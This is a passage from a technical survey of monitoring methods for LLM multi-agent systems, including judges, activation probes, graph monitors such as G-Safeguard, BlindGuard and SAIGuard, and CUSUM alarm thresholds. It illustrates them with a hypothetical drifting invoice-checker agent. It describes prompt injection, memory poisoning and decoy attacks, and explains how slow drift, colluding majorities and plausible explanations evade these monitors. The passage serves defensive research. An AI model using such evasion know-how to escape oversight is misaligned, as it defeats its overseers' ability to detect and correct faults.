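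They also object that no fixed schedule of checks works well. Checking after every step adds a lot of overhead, while less frequent checks may come too late. In another example, an agent found the fault at step 10, but the advisor wrongly concluded that it had not and told it to keep searching. By the next check, five steps later, the agent had decided to give up. Finally, a judge may give different verdicts on the same text, which adds to the agent's own unpredictability. Ding and colleagues had a related problem when five judges disagreed about whether long coding sessions had made agents more or less cautious.

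Judges are useful because they can assess meaning. Suppose checker 7 finds an order for 40 office chairs and approves an invoice for 40 hours of consulting because the totals match. Rules about the sequence of actions will not flag this, because the checker searched, compared and approved in the right order, but a judge that reads both documents may well flag it. Liu and colleagues accept that a model can draw on general knowledge to flag problems that no written rule covers, and that their own list of rules may be incomplete.

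Their results are also more favorable to judges than their argument is. The advisor that checked every five steps beat the fixed rules with standard advice for all three agents, although only narrowly with MiniMax-M2.5. Since that advisor both judged and advised, the experiment can't show how well a model would do if it only raised alarms. The objection to combining the two duties is a good reason to separate them. Designers can ask one model for a verdict and call another for advice only after an alarm.

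What a judge can detect also depends on how much of the record it reads. A judge that reads only the last three steps can recognise a loop, but it can't detect that checker 7 used to hold 30% of invoices with small differences and now holds 2%. A judge that reads the whole record could detect that change, but each check would take more compute as the record grew. A summary takes less compute to read but may leave out the one message that explains the change. Reading more of the record also exposes the judge to more hostile text, since an instruction hidden in an invoice can mislead the judge as well as the checker.

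### Internal activations

Activations are the lists of numbers that each layer of a model computes as it processes text. A probe is a small classifier that reads these numbers and estimates something about the model, such as whether it is about to refuse a request. Because the model computes its activations anyway, reading them takes little extra computation. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) found no detectable delay when a model handled one request at a time, and a delay of 0.067% when it handled eight together.

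In *When Agents Go Rogue*, Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to every agent in a group. Their monitor, AcMAS, takes the final-layer activations at the last token of each response and measures their cosine distance from the average of normal runs. It flags an agent when that distance exceeds 0.12. About 50 normal runs were enough to calculate a good average. Each underlying model needs its own average because activations from different models can't be compared directly.

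The researchers attacked agents with hidden instructions, false tool results and poisoned memories. With the open model GPT-OSS-20B, AcMAS detected 92% to 95% of compromised agents and had false positive rates of 4% to 7%. Computing the scores added 0.22% to the running time. G-Safeguard, which analyses the pattern of messages between agents, had false positive rates of 20% to 26% when agents worked in rounds and 45% to 50% when they worked at their own pace.

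These results come from attacks the researchers planted, with up to 40% of the agents compromised. They do not show that AcMAS would detect an agent that drifted without an attack. Even if it performed equally well in the accounts office, where 2% of checker-days involve drift, about seven in ten of its alarms would be false.

AcMAS could also adapt to slow drift. When agents work in rounds, it updates the normal average after each round, giving 30% weight to the latest activations of agents it has not flagged. This improved detection in the tests, but refreshing a baseline so often can hide gradual change. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that attacks that shift activations gradually remain an unsolved problem.

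Gao found that a monitor can score well on a standard measure and still be nearly useless as an alarm. In one experiment, an agent running on Qwen2.5-7B read a tool's reply that contained an attacker's instruction, and monitors predicted whether the agent would carry it out. One activation monitor had an AUROC of 0.92, which is the probability that a randomly chosen bad run gets a higher score than a randomly chosen good one (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Yet with a threshold intended to keep false alarms to 5%, the monitor caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed the attacker at least once in ten attempts. It usually scored bad runs above good ones, but no bad run scored high enough to cross a threshold that spared almost all the good runs.

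Gao's main activation monitor, which read only the last token before the agent's response, caught 2 of the 38 cases. A monitor that read the visible text also caught 2. When Gao allowed up to 10% false alarms, the main activation monitor caught about half the cases, but its false alarm rate on new tasks was 18.7%. The test had slightly fewer bad cases than planned, and Gao does not conclude that activation monitors fail in general. Adding activations to a text monitor raised detection of high-stakes requests from 38% to 64%, with the threshold set for 5% false alarms.

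Gao also explains why activations cannot reveal anything that is absent from the text. The model computes them from that text, so a perfect reader of the same text could in principle predict at least as well. The advantage of activations is practical, since a small probe may find a signal in them that a text classifier would need much more data or computation to find.

### Measuring a change of character

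Several researchers have tried to measure out-of-character behaviour from a model's activations. *Nautilus Compass* (2026) summarises the best-known early work, *Persona Vectors* (Chen et al., 2025), which found directions in the activations that correspond to traits such as sycophancy, harmful intent and a tendency to make things up. Measuring how far the current activations lie along one of these directions gives a running score for that trait.

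Lu and colleagues measured character more broadly. They had models answer 240 questions in up to 275 roles, including consultant, jester and ghost, and averaged the activations for each role. They subtracted the average across all roles from the average for the model's default character, and called the resulting direction the Assistant Axis. The further an answer's activations lie towards the assistant end, the closer the model is to its usual character.

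To test whether the score predicts harmful behaviour, they first asked the models a harmless question in one of the roles and then made a harmful request. Models whose first answer was further from the assistant end were more likely to comply. The correlation was between 0.39 and 0.52, so the score accounted for roughly 15% to 27% of the variation in harmful answers. First answers near the assistant end were rarely followed by harmful ones. But it is hard to tell from distance alone what role a model has taken on, since the angel and demon roles were about equally far from the assistant, and the demon gave more harmful answers.

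This axis would probably miss checker 7, because a model can stay close to its usual character while politely approving an invoice with no purchase order. A direction made for a particular fault may work better. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) builds directions from personas related to harmful behaviours, and reports that probes using them carry over to new datasets better than probes using the raw activations. The office could try something similar by recording the same model playing a careful checker and then a careless one, though none of these studies tested that.

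All of these measures require the model's weights, which a company does not have if it uses a provider's closed model. *Nautilus Compass* instead proposes matching each prompt against reference anchors and recording which anchor it matched. Model providers' general safety classifiers look for harassment, violence and similar content, and are too coarse to detect an agent that forgets to verify something or makes up an earlier agreement, the kinds of drift that would matter most in the accounts office.

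## Monitoring the messages between agents

A monitor that reads one agent at a time can miss a fault that builds up as a claim passes from agent to agent. Suppose the accounts office lets its checkers message one another. Checker 2 writes that a supplier's purchase orders are late this month. Checker 5 passes this on as a warning that the supplier's orders are not in the database. Checker 7 decides that searching is pointless and approves the €4,000 invoice. The protocol catches the approval but identifies only checker 7 as faulty, and the other checkers would still have the same warning after checker 7 was taken out of service.

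*SentinelAgent* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes failures in which no individual agent may look malicious. The harm comes from small misunderstandings that add up, unclear roles, or agents working with inconsistent versions of the facts. To explain such a failure, a monitor has to reconstruct a chain of events across several agents and rounds.

A small experiment by Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAIGuard*, suggests how large the gap can be. They ran six agents through the same task twice, once normally and once with an attack on a tool used by one agent. They then measured how far the numerical description of each agent's state had moved:

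deviation = ‖attacked state − normal state‖ / ‖normal state‖

No agent's state deviated by more than 3.00%, but the state of the whole system deviated by 51.78%. The second number depends heavily on how the researchers combined the agents' states. If the system's state were a simple average, a gap this wide could arise only if the agents' normal states nearly canceled out, so that the system's deviation was divided by a very small number. The experiment supports monitoring the whole system, but it does not show that the attack did 17 times as much damage to the system as to any one agent.

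### Turning the system into a graph

A graph of the messages represents each agent as a point, called a node, and each message as an arrow, called an edge, from sender to recipient. A message from checker 2 to checker 5 adds an edge from 2 to 5, but not one from 5 to 2. A text model such as Sentence-BERT then turns each response or message into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A program can compare two texts by the cosine similarity of their vectors, which is 1 minus their cosine distance.

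The experiments below use four topologies. In a chain, each agent passes messages to the next. In a tree, messages travel along branches. In a star, one central agent exchanges messages with all the others, as the lead agent does in the accounts office. A random topology links agents without a plan.

The graph contains only what its designers record. When a checker reads a false note in the shared notebook, it receives no message from another agent, so the graph omits this contact unless the designers also log who wrote and read each entry. He et al. make the same point about systems with a shared ledger, where a misleading entry may cause no visible problem until many rounds later.

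### G-Safeguard: learning from labelled attacks

The monitor described by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *G-Safeguard*, runs at the end of every round of discussion, in four steps:

1. It turns each agent's responses so far into a vector for that agent's node, and the messages sent along each edge into a vector for that edge.
2. A graph neural network updates each agent's vector by mixing in the vectors of the agents that sent it messages, together with the messages themselves. Each further layer of the network brings in agents one step further away.
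3. A classifier converts the result into a probability that the agent is under attack.
4. Before the next round, the system deletes every edge that leaves a flagged agent.

This last step is called edge pruning. If the monitor flags checker 7, the system removes the edges from checker 7 to its colleagues and to the lead agent, but keeps the edges that lead to checker 7. Checker 7 can no longer send messages, but it can still receive them, use its tools and write in the notebook.

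Wang and colleagues trained the monitor on conversations they recorded among agents running on GPT-4o-mini. They had told some agents to argue for a wrong answer, pass on an instruction hidden in a tool's reply, or persuade others of a conclusion based on false documents. The training data labeled these agents as attackers.

The main measure is the attack success rate, the share of agents that behave maliciously or answer incorrectly. It includes ordinary mistakes, so it is well above zero even before the agents exchange any messages. The table shows the rate for prompt injection on CSQA, a set of multiple-choice commonsense questions.

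| Model and topology | Defence | Before discussion | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, star | None | 29.1% | 39.4% | 46.6% | 48.8% |
| | G-Safeguard | 29.1% | 28.8% | 28.8% | 29.1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, chain | None | 27.4% | 36.5% | 44.0% | 52.2% |
| | G-Safeguard | 25.1% | 32.3% | 33.3% | 35.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3, random | None | 23.8% | 46.6% | 70.3% | 76.3% |
| | G-Safeguard | 25.0% | 29.4% | 30.6% | 32.2% |

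Pruning stopped the spread almost completely with GPT-4o-mini but only slowed it with Llama, where most of the increase came in the first round. A monitor that acts after each round can't prevent that increase, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some agents have already gone wrong by the time it identifies an attacker. In the accounts office, the lead agent might pay an invoice after a single round of verdicts, so the monitor would have to finish before the payment.

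The benefit also varied with the task. On GSM8K, a set of arithmetic problems, attacks hardly spread even without a defence, so there was little to prevent. The rate for DeepSeek-V3 agents in a chain rose from 8.3% to 10.0% over three rounds. On tool attacks from the InjecAgent test set, G-Safeguard cut the final rate for GPT-4o-mini in a star from 40.2% to 3.6%. But with Claude 3.5 Haiku, the final rate was higher with the defence than without it in all four topologies, for example 29.2% against 20.8% in a chain. The cause is unclear, so an office that adopts such a monitor should test it on the model its agents use.

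A monitor trained on a small group can work on a larger one because the graph neural network applies the same calculation to every node. After training with eight agents, G-Safeguard limited the final attack success rate to 11.5% in a group of 65 agents, compared with 50.8% without a defence.

How often it flags blameless agents is harder to judge. For attacks that used false documents, it recognised attackers with over 75% accuracy in most set-ups, but that figure counts missed attackers and false positives together.

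### BlindGuard: learning from normal runs

Companies rarely have labelled examples of attacks on their own agents, and a monitor trained to recognise one kind of attack may miss another. Miao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *BlindGuard*, therefore trained a monitor using only normal conversations.

BlindGuard describes each agent with three vectors: one for its own response, one for the average response of its neighbours, and one for the average response of the whole group. A small neural network merges them into a single vector. To train the network, the researchers picked some agents at random and added noise to their response vectors, in a random direction and 0.8 times as long as the original vector. Training then pulled the merged vectors of normal agents together and pushed those of the altered agents away.

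In use, BlindGuard gives each agent an anomaly score based on its cosine similarity to all *N* agents in the group:

score of agent *i* = −(1/*N*) × Σ similarity(*i*, *j*)

The agent least like the rest gets the highest score. In most of the tests, BlindGuard flagged the three agents with the highest scores, because the researchers had compromised three.

The paper is inconsistent about what happens next. Its text describes "bidirectional edge pruning" that cuts edges both to and from a flagged agent. But its equation and algorithm keep every edge whose sender is not flagged, so they remove only outgoing edges, as G-Safeguard does. The difference matters when an agent is flagged by mistake, because an agent that still receives the other agents' messages can follow the discussion and correct its own errors. The algorithm also combines all the agents' final responses, for instance by majority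 vote, so a flagged agent's response may still affect the result.

Miao and colleagues compared the two monitors on GPT-4o-mini. The table shows each monitor's AUROC, where 0.5 is chance, and the attack success rate after each round.

| Attack and topology | Defence | AUROC | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection (CSQA), star | None | – | 33.3% | 45.3% | 50.3% |
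| | BlindGuard | 0.86 | 19.3% | 21.3% | 22.0% |
| | G-Safeguard | 1.00 | 18.3% | 19.0% | 19.3% |
| Prompt injection (CSQA), random | None | – | 32.0% | 37.7% | 42.0% |
| | BlindGuard | 0.75 | 24.3% | 28.0% | 30.0% |
| | G-Safeguard | 0.99 | 19.0% | 19.3% | 19.0% |
| False documents (PoisonRAG), star | None | – | 12.7% | 22.3% | 26.0% |
| | BlindGuard | 0.89 | 3.7% | 8.0% | 10.0% |
| | G-Safeguard | 1.00 | 0.0% | 0.7% | 1.7% |

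Labels clearly help when the attack is familiar. But G-Safeguard fell behind BlindGuard when the researchers trained on prompt injection and tested on poisoned memories. G-Safeguard's AUROC fell to between 0.60 and 0.64, depending on the topology, while BlindGuard's was between 0.73 and 0.79. Since nobody can label in advance every way a checker might drift, BlindGuard's modest result is probably the better guide to what to expect in the accounts office.

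The researchers also ran both monitors on conversations with no attack. Accuracy on one set of questions was 90.0% without a defence and between 88.3% and 91.7% with one, and they conclude that pruning does not disrupt normal work. That conclusion may not apply to other kinds of work. If BlindGuard followed its usual rule in these runs, it silenced three agents that had done nothing wrong every time, and accuracy stayed high because every agent was answering the same question. If each agent were processing different invoices, silencing three of them would delay their work.

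In one of the paper's own cases, a false positive improved the group's performance on a quiz, so the score would not reveal the mistake. BlindGuard flagged a properly behaving agent at the center of a star network. An attacker on the edge had already sent that agent a wrong answer, and blocking its outgoing messages kept the error from spreading. In the accounts office, blocking the lead agent's outgoing messages would stop work from reaching the checkers.

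### GUARDIAN: removing the agent that is hardest to reconstruct

Zhou, Wang and Yang, in *GUARDIAN*, use a monitor that learns from the earlier rounds of the discussions it is monitoring, so it needs neither labels nor a collection of normal conversations. It represents each discussion as a graph in which each agent appears once per round, with edges from the agents whose previous responses it read.

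A neural network compresses this graph into short vectors, then uses them to rebuild the content of each agent's response and the pattern of links. Compression loses rare patterns, so the network rebuilds unusual responses less accurately than typical ones. The size of the error is the agent's anomaly score. After each round, GUARDIAN deletes the agent with the highest score, along with all its edges, and repeats the process until the remaining agents agree. This is more drastic than edge pruning because the deleted agent takes no further part.

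In one example, four agents tried to work out how many red marbles were in a bag. After the first round, GUARDIAN deleted an attacker whose answer was 5.950513. After the second, it deleted an agent that had rounded 6.545 to 6. The remaining two agreed on the correct answer, 8.

When one of four GPT-4o agents was under attack, accuracy on a set of mathematics problems was 45.2% in an ordinary debate and 72.1% with the defence. However, accuracy was 70.3% with DyLAN, an existing way of organising agents that Zhou and colleagues class as having no defence. Much of the improvement may therefore come from organising the debate better.

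The paper reports that, with GPT-3.5-turbo, between 8% and 31% of the agents GUARDIAN removed were behaving properly, depending on the dataset and the type of fault. For attacks on a single agent, the range was 8% to 22%, far below the 75% expected if the first removal were chosen at random from the four agents. But a quarter of the agents in those tests were attackers, compared with a base rate of 2% in the accounts office.

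Zhou and colleagues say that wrongly removing an agent does little harm, because the others can do the same work. That was true of their agents, which had no separate roles. As the group grew from four GPT-3.5-turbo agents to seven, accuracy on the mathematics problems fell from 56.2% to 45.5%, while the accuracy of a simpler version that ignored earlier rounds rose from 49.3% to 53.2%.

### SentinelAgent: judging the graph against written policy

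He and colleagues instead ask a language model to judge the graph. Their graph includes tools as well as agents. One version, drawn up before the agents start work, contains every interaction that the system's design allows. Another records what the agents actually do.

The monitor, SentinelAgent, compares the two and applies written security policies at three levels. For a node, it checks whether an agent is keeping to its role and using only its own tools. For an edge, it checks whether an agent is using a message to do something it has no authority to do, such as change the terms of a task. For a path, it follows a series of steps that may each be harmless alone. In the accounts office, a policy could require every claim about a missing order to come from a database search. SentinelAgent could then trace checker 7's approval back through checker 5 to the point where "late" became "not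 in the database". It can raise an alert, rewrite a message or negotiate with the agent concerned.

This monitor can detect even a faulty agent that behaves like the others. If all ten checkers ignored the rule about purchase orders, the monitor could flag all ten for breaking the policy. But someone has to write the right policy, and the monitor has the weaknesses of any model used as a judge, including cost and exposure to hostile text. He and colleagues assume that no attacker can compromise SentinelAgent, which is a large assumption for a model that reads every message.

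The evidence is also limited to two case studies, one of an email assistant and one of Microsoft's general-purpose system Magentic-One. In both, the monitor found problems such as unauthorised tool use. The studies show that the method can work, but not how often it misses a fault or raises a false alarm.

### SAIGuard: simulating a message before delivery

Pruning an edge does not undo a payment or password leak that has already happened, and cutting off a central agent can damage the group's work. Shi and colleagues designed SAIGuard, published in June 2026, to avoid both problems by checking messages before agents act on them.

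When a message arrives for an agent, SAIGuard adds the message's vector to that agent's node in a copy of the graph. The copy also holds a description of every agent's role, memory, tools and past interactions. A graph neural network then passes information along the edges to estimate how the message would change each agent and the whole system. Each layer of the network represents one round of communication. The estimate is rough because the network does not reproduce the agents' reasoning.

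A second network, trained on normal runs, tries to reconstruct the forecast. SAIGuard flags the message if the error for any agent, or for the whole system, is much larger than in normal runs. By default, the limit is the median normal error plus about 4.4 times the median distance from that median. SAIGuard keeps every agent connected. It blocks a flagged message that came from outside, and has the sender rewrite one that someone altered on its way between two agents.

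The table gives the attack success rate for four types of attack, averaged over the four topologies. Each group had eight GPT-4o-mini agents and faced three instances of the attack.

| Attack | No defence | BlindGuard | G-Safeguard | SAIGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection (GSM8K) | 19.3% | 12.5% | 9.4% | 8.5% |
| Tool attacks (InjecAgent) | 54.1% | 28.1% | 18.1% | 9.6% |
| False documents (PoisonRAG) | 51.2% | 39.8% | 39.7% | 3.4% |
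| Altered messages (MMLU) | 14.0% | 0.8% | 2.3% | 0.0% |

SAIGuard did better than the older methods on every attack in Shi and colleagues' tests, but the older methods did much worse there than in earlier work. Against false documents from PoisonRAG on GPT-4o-mini, G-Safeguard held the final rate to between 1.7% and 7.0% in Miao and colleagues' tests, compared with 39.7% in Shi and colleagues' tests. The undefended rate was also about twice as high in Shi and colleagues' tests, so the attacks were probably not the same strength. Results from different papers in this field are not directly comparable, and each new method has so far had its main test in a paper by its inventors.

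On the false-document test, 98.4% of SAIGuard's flags were correct and it caught 99.0% of harmful messages. Without the simulation, those figures were still 95.2% and 96.7%, so most of its ability to detect this attack comes from comparing messages with normal runs. But harmful messages were common in the test. If three in every eight were harmful, the false positive rate was about 1%. With the same error rates, about one flag in three would be wrong if only 2% of messages were harmful.

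SAIGuard would help less against an agent that drifts by itself. Asking for a message again makes sense when the sender is working correctly and somebody tampered with the message in transit. If checker 7 has stopped looking for purchase orders, a second request will probably produce the same approval.

### Whether faulty agents stand out

All these monitors except SentinelAgent depend on a faulty agent looking different. BlindGuard relies on this most directly, because its score compares agents only with one another. A simplified version with five checkers shows how this can fail. In it, two responses of the same kind have a similarity of 1, and two of different kinds have 0.2. The table shows each agent's average similarity to the whole group, including itself, as in BlindGuard's formula. The monitor flags the agents with the lowest average.

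| Situation | Drifting agents | Agents behaving as intended | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| One checker drifts | 0.36 | 0.84 | The drifting checker |
| Two drift in the same way | 0.52 | 0.68 | The two drifting checkers, by a smaller margin |
| Three drift in the same way | 0.68 | 0.52 | The two sound checkers |
| Nobody drifts, but one checker handles only customs invoices | – | 0.36 for the specialist, 0.84 for the rest | The specialist |

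If *k* of *N* agents drift in the same way, and responses of different kinds have similarity *c*, the gap between the two averages is (*N* − 2*k*)(1 − *c*)/*N*. The gap shrinks as more agents drift, reaches zero when half have drifted, and then changes sign. BlindGuard's trained network would change the numbers, but its last step still compares the agents present with one another, so a drifting majority would make the sound agents look abnormal.

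A majority can go wrong quickly. In Wang and colleagues' test of DeepSeek-V3 in a random topology, 76% of agents were wrong after three rounds without a defence. If a monitor of this kind were switched on at that point, it would tend to flag the agents that were still right. It has to act early, while the fault is confined to a few agents. Early action may not be possible in a clone group, where one misleading invoice can cause the same mistake in every checker at once.

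Miao and colleagues tested one form of cooperation between attackers, in which one compromised agent wrote something irrelevant to draw the monitor's attention while the others pushed a wrong answer more subtly. In a star network, the final attack success rate was 17.3% with BlindGuard, 20.0% with G-Safeguard and 35.7% with no defence. These results are encouraging for defence against decoys, but the test used only three compromised agents and did not cover a majority that drifts together.

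Monitors that learn normal behavior in advance are less prone to this reversal. SAIGuard compares the group with earlier clean runs, so it could in principle detect five checkers drifting together, though it would also react to a legitimate change in the work. GUARDIAN learns from the discussion it is monitoring, so it could treat a shared error as normal.

The specialist in the last row gets the same score as the lone drifting checker in the first, so no threshold can separate them. In Miao and colleagues' tests, BlindGuard made similar errors on a question about the chance that a pupil would have to hand in homework. It flagged sound agents because they laid out their reasoning differently or added an assumption, and it missed attackers that stayed on the subject and raised plausible doubts, such as that substitute teachers often collect homework anyway. A checker that approves an invoice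 with a fluent, ordinary-sounding explanation could escape detection in the same way.

These monitors can still work when agents have different roles. Wang and colleagues used a framework called CAMEL to give agents various roles, and G-Safeguard still recognised attackers with more than 80% accuracy. It had learned from examples what attackers' messages looked like, which may matter more than how far an agent differs from its neighbours. The office has no such examples for customs invoices, so it could instead compare the specialist with its own record, or with other customs checkers if it has any, and check every flag against the protocol before cutting an edge.

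## Setting the alarm threshold and counting false alarms

Most monitors score each message or agent and raise an alarm when the score reaches a threshold, which somebody has to choose. A lower threshold catches more drift but also flags more agents that are working properly. The right choice depends on how many checks the monitor makes, how rare drift is, and how much harm each kind of mistake does.

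### Many checks a day

Suppose the ten checkers send 200 messages a day between them, and a monitor wrongly flags 1% of normal messages. The chance of a day with no false alarm is 0.99^200, or 13%. The monitor therefore has an 87% chance of raising at least one false alarm on a given day, and it averages two a day. If the office will accept a false alarm on one day in twenty, the monitor can wrongly flag only about one message in 3,900.

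*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) applies the same arithmetic to a monitor that checks every token a model writes. The monitor can raise a false alarm at any token, so in texts of about 120 tokens, keeping false alarms to 1% of texts requires a rate of roughly one in 10,000 tokens. A false positive rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether it is per token, per message or per day.

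The 87% figure depends on false flags being independent. In practice they tend to cluster. For example, a supplier with an odd invoice layout may cause twenty in one morning. The average would still be two a day, but more days would have none.

### Rare drift

If *b* is the base rate of drift, the share of flags that are correct is

precision = *b* × true positive rate / (*b* × true positive rate + (1 − *b*) × false positive rate)

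Suppose checkers drift on 1% of agent-days, and the monitor flags 90% of those days and 5% of the others. In 1,000 agent-days, it flags 9 of the 10 with drift and about 50 of the 990 without, so only about 15% of the flagged agent-days involve drift.

Catching every case of drift would raise the monitor's precision only to 17%, whereas cutting its false positive rate from 5% to 1% would raise precision to 48%. Running a second check on flagged agents only, with the monitor's original error rates, would raise precision to 77% if the two made mistakes independently. Monitors that read the same messages will often make the same mistakes, so the second check should use different data, such as the log of database searches.

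### When quarantine is worth its cost

A flag that is probably wrong can still justify action. Let *p* be the probability that a flagged agent is drifting. Let C_false be the cost of quarantining a sound agent, and C_miss the loss that quarantine would prevent if the agent is drifting. Quarantine then has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × C_false, and leaving the agent alone has an expected cost of *p* × C_miss. Quarantine is cheaper when

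*p* > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

Suppose quarantining a sound checker costs €200 in delays and staff time, and a drifting checker would lose the company €4,000 if left running. Quarantine is worth its cost when *p*, the probability that the checker is drifting, is above 4.8%, so a flag that is right 15% of the time is enough. If quarantine costs €1,000, the threshold rises to 20%, and the office should look for more evidence before acting on that flag. Quarantining the lead agent would stop all payments. If that costs €20,000 and the possible loss is still €4,000, the office should be at least 83% sure that the agent is drifting.

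These decisions depend heavily on the base rate, which a new system's operators don't know. If checkers drift on 0.1% of agent-days instead of 1%, less than 2% of the same flags are correct, and even the €200 quarantine isn't worth it. An office could start with cheaper responses, such as having a person examine flagged work. The office would also learn how many flags are real, though it would need to examine some unflagged work to learn how much drift the monitor misses.

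### Letting evidence accumulate

One flag on checker 7 may be bad luck, but several in an hour probably are not. A CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, keeps a running total of the evidence. *Many Steps into One* (2026) traces the method to a 1954 paper by Page, and the version for yes-or-no flags to Reynolds and Stoumbos in 1999. After each message, the monitor updates the total:

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + log-likelihood ratio)

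The log-likelihood ratio compares how probable the latest observation is under drift and under normal behaviour. Suppose the monitor flags 1% of normal messages and 30% of a drifted checker's messages. A flag adds ln(0.30/0.01), or 3.40, to the running total, and a clean message adds ln(0.70/0.99), or −0.35. The monitor raises an alarm when the total reaches 5. One flag is not enough, but two are if at most five clean messages come between them.

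| Clean messages between two flags | Total before the second flag | Total after it | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.40 | 6.80 | Yes |
| 5 | 1.67 | 5.07 | Yes |
| 6 | 1.32 | 4.72 | No |
| 10 | 0 | 3.40 | No |

The total is kept at or above zero so that an agent's past clean messages don't offset later flags. *Sequential Change Point Detection for PSK Modulation Switching* (2026), a paper on radio signals, explains that a negative total at the moment of change delays detection because it must first climb back to zero. Without this limit, a checker with 100 clean messages would have a total of −35 and need twelve flags in a row to cause an alarm.

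Suppose each checker has its own total and sends 20 messages a day. With these numbers, a sound checker causes a false alarm about once in 1,800 messages. Across all ten checkers, that is about one false alarm every nine days, compared with two a day if every flag raised an alarm. But a checker that starts to drift sends about seven messages on average before the alarm, instead of about three.

The rule detects drift more slowly if the drift is milder than its designers expected. If the monitor flagged only 5% of a drifted checker's messages, the total would tend to fall, and the alarm would take about 90 messages to go off. A second total tuned to a smaller change would catch this drift sooner, but it would add false alarms.

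The calculation also treats messages as independent. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) describes an alarm that does not need this assumption. Its designers register a reference rate in advance, and its guaranteed limit on false alarms holds as long as the chance of a flag, given everything that has happened so far, never exceeds that rate. The odd supplier's invoices could still violate this condition, because for one morning the chance of a flag on a normal message would be far above 1%.

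### Limits have to fit the system

A limit that works on one model may fail on another. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested alarm rules developed on GPT-4o-mini, unchanged, on two other models. The CUSUM rule caught 6 of 18 drifting conversations with Llama-3 70B and 1 of 18 with Gemma 3 12B. A simpler threshold rule caught 11 with Llama and 16 with Gemma, but it also raised false alarms in 6 and 3, respectively, of the 12 conversations without drift.

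*KAISEN* (2026) found similar variation in simulated changes to medical risk models. At one setting, all 27 false alarms came from one of three groups of runs, while 7 of the 8 missed changes came from another. The paper therefore recommends no standard limit and advises operators to choose an acceptable false alarm rate first, then find the limit that achieves it on normal data from their own system.

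Even normal data may keep changing. *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) simulated five agents that questioned one another about facts, some of which changed over time. The monitor raised an alarm when a measure of the whole group moved more than *k* standard deviations from its average. If this measure followed a bell curve, normal behaviour would trigger a false alarm 4.6% of the time with *k* = 2 and 0.3% with *k* = 3.

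When the researchers calculated the limits once, from an early period, the monitor raised repeated false alarms as the agents learned. Recalculating the limits from the previous 200 steps removed most of these alarms. The researchers then made one agent replace up to 75% of its answers with a meaningless phrase. The monitor detected this when the change took 10 steps, but mostly missed it when the change took 800. The slower change also did more lasting damage to the other agents' accuracy. In further simulations that replaced the language model with a simple formula, slower changes caused fewer alarms at every *k* they tried.

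Helm and colleagues conjecture that every monitor faces this trade-off between tolerating honest learning and catching slow drift. A limit that adjusts itself to keep alarms at a fixed rate probably faces it too. *Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (2025) proposes such a limit for a CUSUM, but its proof about false alarms assumes no drift. If checker 7 drifted and caused more alarms, the adjustment could raise the limit to bring the alarm rate back down.

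### Flagging a fixed number of agents

Some evaluations avoid choosing a threshold by flagging the same number of agents every time. In *Explainable and Fine-Grained Safeguarding of LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (December 2025), Pan, Liu and colleagues tested a monitor called XG-Guard with a "defense budget" of three, so it labelled the three agents with the highest anomaly scores as attackers, as in most tests of BlindGuard.

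This rule flags three agents a day even when every agent is working properly, because some agents always have the highest scores. If each of the ten checkers drifts on 1% of days, independently of the others, no checker drifts on about 90% of days. Over 100 days, the rule would produce 300 flags for only about 10 drifting agent-days, so at least 29 of every 30 flags would be false even if the ranking were perfect. The rule would also miss at least two drifting checkers if five drifted at once.

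Pan and colleagues report no false positive rate. They mainly measure detection with AUROC, which needs no threshold. They state that it exceeds 0.90 in every setting, but their results include values of 0.87 and just under 0.90. These values indicate good ranking, but an operator cannot use them to decide when to flag nobody.

Flagging a fixed number of checkers makes more sense for inspection than for quarantine. If one person has time to review three checkers a day, they could review the three with the highest scores. For quarantine, the office could record the highest score among its ten checkers on each of 200 clean days, and set the threshold so that only 10 of those scores exceed it. It would then expect a false alarm on about one clean day in twenty, however many checkers it has.

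### Detectors that flag ordinary work

Two studies show that a detector can score well on attacks and still do badly on normal work. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) tested fifteen detectors that look for hidden instructions in text an agent receives from its tools. To get text known to be harmless, Liu ran the correct tool calls for 97 tasks from AgentDojo, a set of simulated office and travel tasks, without planting any attacks. This produced 339 tool outputs.

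ProtectAI v2 flagged 30.1% of the harmless AgentDojo outputs. If a single flag stops a task, it would have stopped 69.1% of the tasks. The tasks averaged 3.5 outputs each, and independent flags at that rate would stop about 71% of them, so the same compounding that turns a 1% false alarm rate per message into 87% per day explains nearly all of the stopped tasks. On a second set of tasks, from simulated customer service, ProtectAI v2 flagged 66.9% of harmless outputs. Other detectors did far better. Horizon-Labs, for example, flagged none of the AgentDojo outputs and 0.7% of the customer service ones.

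ProtectAI v2 flagged only 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of emails, so a test on ordinary prose would not have revealed its problem with false alarms. The harmless outputs it flagged contained no instructions. Another detector, PIGuard, gave its highest score to a message confirming a password update.

Raising the threshold did not fix these detectors. When Liu set each one to flag 1% of harmless outputs, ProtectAI v2 caught 0.5% of the attacks in AgentDojo and PIGuard caught 2.1%. PIGuard caught 95.1% on the BIPIA benchmark, but its developers had trained it on similar examples from BIPIA. Horizon-Labs caught 82.2% on AgentDojo and all of the attacks in the customer service tasks. Even these figures are probably too high, because Liu chose each threshold using the same harmless outputs used in the test, and the attacks were not tailored to the detector.

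The format of the text sometimes affects false alarms more than the threshold does. When Liu removed the field labels from one set of tool outputs and left only the values, PIGuard's false positive rate fell from 20.0% to 6.7%, and the detector still caught almost as many attacks. An office could try this with its invoices before replacing a detector.

The other study, *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (Leong, first published June 2026), concerns a detector that its author rejected. Leong looked for a pattern in which an agent reads a fact from memory and then sends an email. Attacks that plant false instructions in memory produce this pattern whenever the agent has to use a logged tool to read those instructions. A classifier based on such patterns reached an AUROC of 0.99.

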